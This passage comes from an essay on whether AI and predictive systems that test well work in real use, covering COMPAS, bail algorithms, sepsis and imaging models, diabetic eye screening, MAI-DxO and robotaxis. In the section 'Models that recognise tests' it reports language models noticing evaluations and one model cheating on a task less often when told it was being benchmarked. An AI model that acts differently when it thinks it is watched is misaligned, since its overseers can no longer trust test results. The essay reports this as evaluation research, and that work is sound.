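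- **Social outcomes are hard to predict.** Some people commit crimes on the spur of the moment, for example.
- **Errors fall unevenly on different groups.** Adjusting the algorithm does not remove the conditions that made the groups differ.
- **Proper appeals are expensive.** People need an explanation, access to their data, and someone with the time to correct mistakes, all of which eats into the savings from automation.
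- **People adapt to the system.** COMPAS's questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that some people need to be "treated roughly", and it is not hard to guess the safer answer.

Greater accuracy would by definition make outcomes more predictable, and local data could make a tool better suited to the place that uses it, but neither would do much about the other problems. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low accident risk according to a model. Several problems follow, most of which could occur even with an excellent model. Wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are refused more often. Some families move house to improve their children's scores. People who are refused can't find out why, so they can't appeal effectively.

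Wang and colleagues also dispute a popular defence of prediction in public policy. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a prediction of rain because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real case that simple. A student may be likely to leave college because she is struggling or because she is moving to another city. The prediction that she will leave may be equally accurate either way, but tutoring would help only if she is struggling.

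They conclude that predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate until its developers and users show otherwise. They would require the strongest justification when a system imposes a burden, such as detention, on people who can't go elsewhere. As alternatives, they suggest simple published rules, lotteries among qualified applicants when there isn't enough for everyone, and addressing the underlying problem, for instance by helping defendants get to court.

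The evidence justifies suspicion of these systems more than a general verdict against them. Wang and colleagues report some evidence of each shortcoming in each of the eight systems, but much of it is partial and comes from research on similar systems or from their own analysis. Several of the objections also apply to people. Judges also predict reoffending, often from the same arrest records. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative did serious harm, so someone still has to compare the system with the judge.

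### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

COMPAS scores defendants from one to ten on each of three scales: risk before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, treated how COMPAS weighs the facts as a trade secret. Eric Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not check his score's accuracy and that the judge had sentenced him based on group data. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but restricted how judges may use the scores.

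The evidence on COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. A New York study reported that its general scale was 71% accurate. In California, researchers found little evidence in 2007 that COMPAS predicted reoffending at all. A later study there gave the general scale a value of 0.70, which met the conventional standard, but the violence scale fell short. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population. Another study found that sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests together predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

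Julia Dressel and Hany Farid later found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms were more accurate than people on all three of the other datasets they tried. The gap was particularly large when people were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such immediate feedback, so the original experiment probably made human judgment look better than it is.

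The court thought that Loomis had enough chance to challenge the score. He could see the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him, and correct any that were wrong. He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. But he could not find out how much each answer counted toward the score. If he had shown that one of his 12 recorded arrests was an error, neither he nor the judge could have said whether correcting it would change the score.

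The Wisconsin Supreme Court therefore told judges not to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it must not be the determining factor, and the judge has to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also warn judges about the trade secrecy, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study, the possible racial disparities, and the fact that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals. (The same difficulty about applying group figures to one person arises when lawyers offer purely statistical evidence at a trial.)

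Some of these limits would make sense even for a perfect forecast. A sentence is supposed to reflect both how much punishment the offender deserves and what he may do next, and COMPAS estimates only the second. Because of his age, a 19-year-old might be much more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old who committed the same crime, but that does not mean he deserves more years in prison.

Other limits are harder to apply. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Suppose a judge is undecided between prison and probation, and a high score leads her to choose prison. She has other reasons for the sentence, as the court requires, but she would have chosen probation without the score. If the score never changes a decision, it is hard to see why she should look at it. The judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that he would have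 imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The law review article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

The justices had trouble finding out how COMPAS worked. Northpointe asked to submit a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, and the court refused. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the refusal a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get."

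### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) summarises the findings. The overall share of errors was similar for black and white defendants, but among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had disproportionately classified black defendants as high-risk. White defendants were more likely to get a low score and then reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and its defenders could point out that a high score was about as likely to be right for a black defendant as for a white one.

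Both sides can be right about the numbers. Imagine that a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups and releases them all, so that everyone can see what happens. In both groups the tool has a positive predictive value of 70%, and it misses 30% of those who reoffend:

| | Group where 50% reoffend | Group where 30% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 (70%) | 210 (70%) |
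| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 150 (30%) | 90 (13%) |
| Flags that are right | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| All outputs that are right | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

A judge can be equally confident in a flag whichever group the defendant comes from. But among people who would not have reoffended, the tool flags 30% in the first group and 13% in the second. These percentages are the tool's false positive rates.

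The reason is arithmetical. If *r* is the share of a group that reoffends and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

false positive rate = *r* / (1 − *r*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

When two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same sensitivity, their false positive rates can differ only because of *r* / (1 − *r*), which is 1 in the first group and 3/7 in the second. A much better tool, with both measures at 90%, would lower the false positive rates to 10% and about 4%. Far fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but the first group's false positive rate would still be 2.3 times the second's. The gap would close only if the tool made no false flags.

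A court could insist on equal false positive rates. But to lower the first group's rate to 13% while keeping 70% of its flags correct, the tool would have to miss 350 of the 500 people in that group who go on to reoffend. The court could instead set a different threshold for each group, but it would then detain one person and release another with the same estimated risk because their races differ.

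Wang and colleagues conclude that no single measure of fairness is the correct one. The choice depends partly on whose position you take. A judge wants to know how likely a flag is to be right, while someone who would never have reoffended cares about her chance of being flagged anyway. The reoffending figures are also questionable because they usually count arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of the first group for the same behaviour, then some of the difference between 50% and 30% comes from policing, and the tool's reliability is less equal across the groups than it appears.

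### Whether judges do any better

None of this shows that defendants would be better off without algorithms. The strongest evidence that they might be worse off is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to release defendants or keep them in jail before trial. These decisions are unusually well suited to prediction because they are supposed to depend on what the defendant would do if released.

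Researchers know what released defendants did but not what jailed ones would have done. To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on two facts: courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm jail the riskiest first, until the share jailed matched that of the stricter judges. Since both sets of judges saw similar defendants, the researchers could compare the algorithm's results with those of the stricter judges.

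One simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Much of this "crime" was failure to return to court, the risk that New York's judges were supposed to consider. Violent crime would fall too, and courts could make these gains while reducing racial disparities. With the largest reduction in jailing, about 42 of every 100 people whom judges jailed could have been at home. They are defendants too, so a court that rejects the algorithm out of respect for defendants owes them an explanation. According to Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct.

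A simulation in which the algorithm decides shows only what might happen if courts followed it. In practice, a judge sees the score and decides for herself. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, sometimes with a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. A tool that would reduce disparities if courts always followed it might increase them when judges use it only as advice.

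The bail study also compares ways of choosing whom to jail but doesn't consider ways to reduce the need for jail. Some defendants miss court because they have no transport or forget the date. An algorithm could accurately predict these absences, and a court could use the prediction to detain the defendants or to arrange a ride for them.

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues made a more general complaint, that critics hold algorithms to a double standard. People demand to know how an algorithm works internally, but nobody can inspect a judge's thinking that way, and the reasons a judge gives may be as incomplete as a doctor's. When we ask a judge to justify a sentence, we want to know her aims and the facts she considered, not how her brain produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm's decisions should be explained in the same way, rather than by describing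 its internal architecture.

This argument is persuasive against anyone who wants defendants to receive the source code. It is a weaker defense of COMPAS, which gave Loomis three bars on a chart. The judge at least gave reasons that an appeal court could examine, namely the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. A judge with odd ideas about risk also affects only the people who come before her, whereas a tool built on the same ideas would affect every court that bought it. But a tool's faults are easier to find and correct, as London argued about medical software.

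### What decision subjects are owed

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh avoids the accusation of a double standard by making the same demand of people and machines. *The Right to Explanation* begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K., try him and execute him without telling him the charge. No algorithm is involved, but Josef K. still lacks the ability to engage in what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*. He has no say in the rules, can't adjust his behaviour to comply with them, and can't show that somebody has made a mistake.

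Vredenburgh thinks that people have a right to explanations when they need them to protect these abilities, provided the burden is tolerable. People hold this right against institutions that they can't reasonably avoid and in which some people have power over others. The right covers explanations of the rule and the reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or to how an official applied it. It also covers explanations of what people would generally have to do to get a different result, such as which debts to pay off before applying for a loan.

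Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough for people to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, realised that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a parent with legal training and would have learned little from the score. Vredenburgh therefore also proposes giving people free expert help, much as caseworkers have traditionally told benefit claimants which form they forgot to sign.

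To keep the cost down, she asks for a general description of the rules rather than a full account of each decision. An Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits shows how useful such a description can be. The system assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly through the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong in their own cases. In the Netherlands, by contrast, a welfare fraud algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Many of the accusations were based on incorrect data, which the parents had no way to correct, according to Wang and colleagues. The scandal brought down the government.

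Accuracy does little to weaken this argument. If a system is right about 99% of people, the other 1% still need a way to prove that it is wrong about them, and officials may be less inclined to believe them. Complexity is a bigger problem for the argument, because a simple description of a very complicated model may be wrong in exactly the cases where someone needs it. Vredenburgh accepts this, and would forbid opaque systems that impose serious harms if people have no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. Loomis could have used a perfect explanation to contest an error, but it would have done little to help him lower his risk, because his scores rested largely on his criminal record.

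Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. According to MINT's summary in *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they think explanations can be useful, but a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation is worthless to someone who has no means of appeal.

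Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, both in how they weigh the evidence and in how they decide what to do, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. The duty includes accuracy, but it also includes taking account of available evidence and excluding evidence that is morally inadmissible. Suppose a defendant has just completed a drug treatment programme, and the risk tool has no place to record it. The tool may be right about most people with his record, but a judge who simply adopts its score has not properly considered him, and explaining the decision to him afterwards would not correct that.

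Accurate evidence can also be improper to use. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law with statistics about young men's drinking, but the court held that these could not justify treating individuals differently by sex. Loomis cited the case because COMPAS takes sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that considering sex makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It did not have to decide whether considering sex denied men equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim.

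Tech Policy Press distinguishes two kinds of fairness that the EU's data protection law and its AI Act are meant to protect in automated decisions. Substantive fairness includes accuracy, non-discrimination and proportionality, while procedural fairness includes due process, human oversight and a right to an explanation. A system could do well on one kind and fail on the other.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she might not pay. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must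 show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Loomis had asked for something similar but did not get it. The data protection law behind the ruling covers most public agencies as well as companies, but police and criminal courts mostly come under a separate directive, so a European defendant in Loomis's position could not simply rely on this ruling.

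## Whether accuracy in tests carries over to use

Wisconsin's judges used COMPAS before anyone had tested it on defendants in Wisconsin. Many American hospitals took a similar risk with a model that estimates how likely each patient is to develop sepsis. Epic, whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites had put the model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their patients, its AUROC was 0.63, and it missed 67% of those with sepsis.

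A system that tested well can still work poorly in use because the new patients differ from those in the original test, its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing, it learned accidental features of the data, or a good average hid bad results for some patients.

### New patients and new hospitals

Andrew Wong and colleagues published the Michigan study in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, and *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites this figure as a reason for hospitals to run their own tests.

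Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and reports a combined figure of 0.65. Almost all the variation came from real differences between the hospitals rather than from chance, so a hospital could not have predicted its own result from Epic's figures.

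Different patients were probably only part of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as a clue may also have mattered. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order partly reflects her suspicion, though in a test on old records it can look like a prediction.

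Epic released a new version in 2022. It dropped the features that researchers had criticised, and each hospital could adjust it to its own past patients before switching it on. Wong and colleagues tested it during live use on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
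| Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This is a large improvement. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. This time, Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were fairly close to what hospitals got. The new version also tended to flag patients before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the usual tests, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites.

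But a hospital can't rely on another hospital's results. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more of its septic patients. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's, mainly because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The table also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Those patients were already septic when the model had little data, and emergency room doctors still have to treat them. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

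### Predicting the wrong thing

The sepsis model at least predicted roughly what doctors wanted to know. Hospitals and insurers use ImpactPro and similar commercial scores to choose very sick patients for extra care, but these scores have often predicted cost rather than illness, because cost is easy to find in insurance records and sick people generally cost more.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such score in a 2019 study in *Science*. They had the scores, later costs and illnesses of 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

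This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on black patients than on equally ill white patients. A patient who has trouble getting to a clinic, or whose doctor refers her to fewer specialists, costs less without being any healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that enrolling people according to their health instead would have raised the black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

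No test of how well the score predicted costs would have revealed this problem, and even perfect cost predictions would not have fixed it. The researchers worked with the developer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Changing the score to predict a mixture of costs and health reduced the excess illness among black patients with the same scores as white patients by 84%.

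Medical labels can be unreliable even when they are about health. Hanhart and Zohar point out that developers train diagnostic systems on images labelled by experts, who disagree with one another. A system that agrees with one panel of eye doctors 95% of the time might agree less with another panel, and neither figure would measure how often the system is right about a patient's eyes.

### Learning accidents of the data

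A system can also predict the right label from irrelevant features, as the COVID-19 networks did when they used the text printed on X-rays. In a 2018 study of pneumonia, John Zech and colleagues measured how much this can inflate a score. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.82 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

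The network had learned a shortcut, which was to use the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones, and a network could identify an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai one above every NIH one, would have scored 0.86.

The researchers caught this because the shortcut did not work in Indiana, but other shortcuts work almost everywhere. Hospitals often use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so a network that recognises portable machines can identify sicker patients at most hospitals. It could do well in external validation, but a doctor who orders a bedside X-ray already knows that her patient is very ill. Testing at more hospitals therefore helps find accidental features that vary between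 hospitals, but is unlikely to reveal those they share.

### Weak groups inside a strong average

Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a different problem in a 2020 study of a network that detects pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the chest and makes a lung collapse. The network had a respectable overall AUROC of 0.87. Doctors treat pneumothorax by draining the air through a chest tube, which shows up on X-rays. The network scored 0.94 on patients who had a tube and 0.77 on patients who did not. It was therefore worse at detecting the condition in untreated patients, the only ones who would gain much from having a computer detect it.

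A high overall score can easily hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose a system finds only half of the cancers in a group that accounts for one cancer in 20, but 97.4% of the cancers in everyone else. Its overall sensitivity is still 95%.

Doctors have weak spots too, but Hanhart and Zohar argue that theirs are less dangerous in one respect. A tired radiologist's misses are scattered among many kinds of patient, and a colleague will miss different ones, whereas a model tends to miss the same kind of patient in every hospital that uses it. But once a model's weak spot is found, the developer can correct it everywhere at once, which is impossible with radiologists.

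A group of patients for whom a model does worse is hard to find if nobody has recorded who belongs to it. Hospitals record age and sex, so a developer can easily check whether a model does worse for older women. But nobody had recorded which patients had chest tubes, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had to suspect that the tubes mattered and then look for them in the X-rays.

### A favourable case: screening for diabetic eye disease

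Despite these failures, test results can carry over to use. IDx-DR, the system that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, did well in a trial designed to resemble ordinary use. Michael Abràmoff, the founder of the company that makes it, published the results with colleagues in 2018.

The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics who had no previous diagnosis of the eye disease. Clinic staff who were new to the work took the photographs after brief training. An independent reading centre judged whether each person had the disease, using more detailed images that IDx-DR never received. Before the study began, the researchers finalised the system and decided that its sensitivity had to exceed 85% and its specificity 82.5%. Among the 819 people with usable results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

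The design dealt with several of the problems above. The system had to work with the clinics' own staff and patients, and the label came from better evidence than the system had. However, about 24% of the participants had the disease, partly because the researchers recruited extra people whose blood sugar was poorly controlled. This gave them enough cases to measure sensitivity, but made a positive result more likely to be right than in most clinics.

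Later results were mostly good. A study published in 2021 by researchers including company staff tested IDx-DR on 2,680 people in a Spanish screening programme. The system found every case that needed a referral and correctly cleared 82% of the people who did not need one. Only about 4% of the people needed a referral, so roughly four in five of its referrals were unnecessary. That may be acceptable in screening, since the next step is an eye examination and the disease can cause blindness.

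In an earlier Dutch study, the measured accuracy of IDx-DR depended heavily on how the photographs were labelled. Amber van der Heijden and colleagues ran the system on photographs from a diabetes programme and compared its results with those of three specialists. On the same photographs, its sensitivity was 91% under one widely used grading scheme and 68% under another, though the 91% is based on few cases. The researchers also had to leave out more than a third of the patients because their photographs were not good enough.

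Other systems for the same disease have now been tested a good deal in practice. Hanhart and Zohar cite a pooled AUROC in real clinics of 0.96 for disease that needs a referral and 0.97 for disease that threatens sight. They consider this the most favourable area in medicine for AI, because the photographs are standardised and plentiful. A buyer still has to test the particular product. In a 2021 study, Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven systems on photographs of nearly 24,000 American veterans, and sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

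### What a simulated patient leaves out

In October 2026 Microsoft published a simulation study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents discuss a case as a panel of doctors might. The company announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80% and physicians got 47%.

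An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the simulation. The player, whether a doctor or an AI, starts with a few lines about a patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case report and releases only the information the player asks for. When the player gives a diagnosis, another model compares it with the published one.

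This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because the player has to decide what to find out. To check that the AI had not memorised the answers, the researchers kept the 56 newest cases hidden during development. The journal had published most of these after the underlying models' training ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 cases as on the rest.

But the published reports do not answer every question a player might ask, so the Gatekeeper makes up plausible answers. In a sample case about a breathless 63-year-old woman, it invented her medication list, past operations and job. Nobody can know whether the real woman's answers would have helped or misled the player.

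The Gatekeeper also answers clearly and at once, while real patients forget things, leave out what embarrasses them, and describe the same pain differently to different doctors. A player's score doesn't account for the pain or risk of some tests, or for the chance that a patient gets worse while waiting for results, which can take a week. It also doesn't reflect a doctor's ability to see that someone looks ill before asking anything.

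In the 2025 version, every patient had a serious and puzzling illness, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. They also did not know how well it would handle everyday complaints. The emergency cases in the new study provide some evidence on everyday complaints. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public collection of real emergency department records.

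The comparison with doctors is also limited. A generalist would normally refer a patient like those in the journal's cases to specialists, and the study included no specialists. Its physicians did much better once they were allowed to look things up, so another change in their working conditions might narrow the gap again. The gap is still very wide, particularly on the emergency cases, which are closer to what generalists see. The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO can diagnose from a written record better than a generalist working alone, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a patient in the room.

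Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The records in MIMIC-IV-ED come from the same hospital, so the study will show whether the results hold for patients as well as for records, but other hospitals will need their own tests. They may also need to repeat those tests, since much of the system's performance comes from the language model inside it, and companies replace those models every few months.

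### Models that recognise tests

Language models bring a further problem, because they can often detect that they are being tested. Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often generate text stating that they are in an evaluation and speculating about its purpose, and that they occasionally change their behaviour in response. The researchers studied tests of safe behaviour rather than diagnostic accuracy. But if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the results may not show what it will do in use.

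For example, in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a task on which it was tempting to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

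Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse on decisions in safety tests than on similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction in the middle of a long task. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results considerably, and giving it a false purpose made its results worse. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly tended to have the largest gaps.

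So a test score may be too high or too low, depending on how the model interprets the test. This hardly matters for EchoNext, since an ECG looks much the same in a test as in a clinic. It could matter for a system like MAI-DxO. If a language model recognises a puzzle from a medical journal, giving more weight to rare diseases would raise its score, because journals rarely publish puzzles about common complaints. In a family doctor's office, the same habit could lead to many unnecessary tests. Nobody has shown that MAI-DxO does this. A hospital could check by running the system on its real patients for a few months, without showing doctors the answers, and comparing those answers with what the patients turned out to have.

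### How much evidence rare failures need

Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate matters, and a test can easily be too small to reveal them. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 3,000 scans and finds no dangerous mistakes. If the chance of such a mistake is *p* for each scan, and the scans are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. If the system reads 100,000 scans a year, it could still make nearly 100 dangerous mistakes a year.

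After *n* cases with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Even if MAI-DxO had made no dangerous errors on the 304 journal cases, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous errors would be about 1 in 100. In a test of 3,000 cases, a single failure would raise the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

The test cases also have to be independent of each other and similar to those the system will be used on later. A test on 3,000 scans of 300 patients provides less evidence than a test on scans of 3,000 patients. If all the scans come from one machine, the test provides very little evidence about a failure that happens only on another.

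Driverless cars are the clearest example because human drivers set a difficult standard. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They concluded that companies could not do this by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

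Companies put driverless cars on the road anyway, and there is now much more evidence about their safety. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, published a comparison in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They also had 85% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even a 39% reduction would be a big improvement.

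The researchers work for Waymo, and they had to use some judgement to estimate the human crash rate because people do not report every minor crash to the police. Serious crashes are more likely to be reported, and a difference of 85% is too large for small adjustments to remove. The results are strong evidence that, for injuries, the cars are safer than human drivers on the kinds of road where Waymo operated.

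Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths than about serious crashes. Human drivers would average fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025 and has driven many more since, but at the average human rate there would still be about a one in five chance of no deaths in 127 million miles. It is reasonable to expect that cars with far fewer serious crashes will also kill fewer people, but this could be wrong if fatal crashes have different causes from the more common serious ones.

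What counts as a failure also matters. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into several vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. Few people would blame the Waymo. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver would almost certainly have known that she was there. A company's cars can drive millions of miles without meeting such a situation, so their crash rate is weak evidence of how they will handle one.

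If a software update changes how Waymo's cars drive, the miles driven by the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. A company that updates its cars often may never drive 275 million miles with the same software.

### What regulators ask for beyond accuracy

American and European regulators ask for more than a good test score, but neither set of rules includes a threshold that every system must meet.

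In the United States, most AI devices reach the market by *clearance*, the route EchoNext took. The developer has to show the FDA that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Developers usually do this with evidence of how well the device performs its task, and often don't need a trial showing that patients do better. A device with no suitable predecessor can follow another route, as IDx-DR did in 2018. The FDA then set conditions for later products of the same kind, which address several of the problems above. Developers must supply clinical data on performance, train users to take good photographs and test whether the training works. The label must explain how the device's results depend on the way people use it.

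The FDA also lets a developer submit a plan for future updates that states what it may change and how it will test each change. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. This makes it easier to correct weak spots, but a hospital's own test results may then come from a version it no longer has.

Some software is exempt from these requirements because American law does not treat it as a medical device. To qualify for the exemption, software that advises doctors must, among other things, let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Congress thus adopted something like the Explanation View, but only as a condition of the exemption. Software that analyses scans or ECGs can't qualify even if its outputs can be explained well, and the FDA can clear it without any explanation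 of those outputs.

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include most AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, and many systems that courts, police, employers and benefits agencies use to judge people. Accuracy is one requirement among several. Developers must state how accurate a system is, including for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. Their data must be suitably representative and account for where the system will be used, which the Epic model showed to be important. They must also manage foreseeable risks, keep logs and continue collecting evidence of performance after the sale.

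The Act also requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop it, and they must stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much. Even if the developer builds in a way to stop the system, a hospital that uses it still has to give somebody the time and authority to do so.

The EU AI Act's duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for systems used by courts, employers and agencies, and from August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that developers need were not ready. Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including a ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime, however accurate the prediction is.

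## Whether accurate predictions lead to better outcomes

The FDA can clear a diagnostic system without a trial showing that patients do better when doctors use it. But even a very accurate prediction can mislead a doctor who is choosing a treatment, because she needs to know what difference that treatment would make. A model trained on old records estimates what will happen to a patient who gets the kind of care that earlier patients got.

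### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

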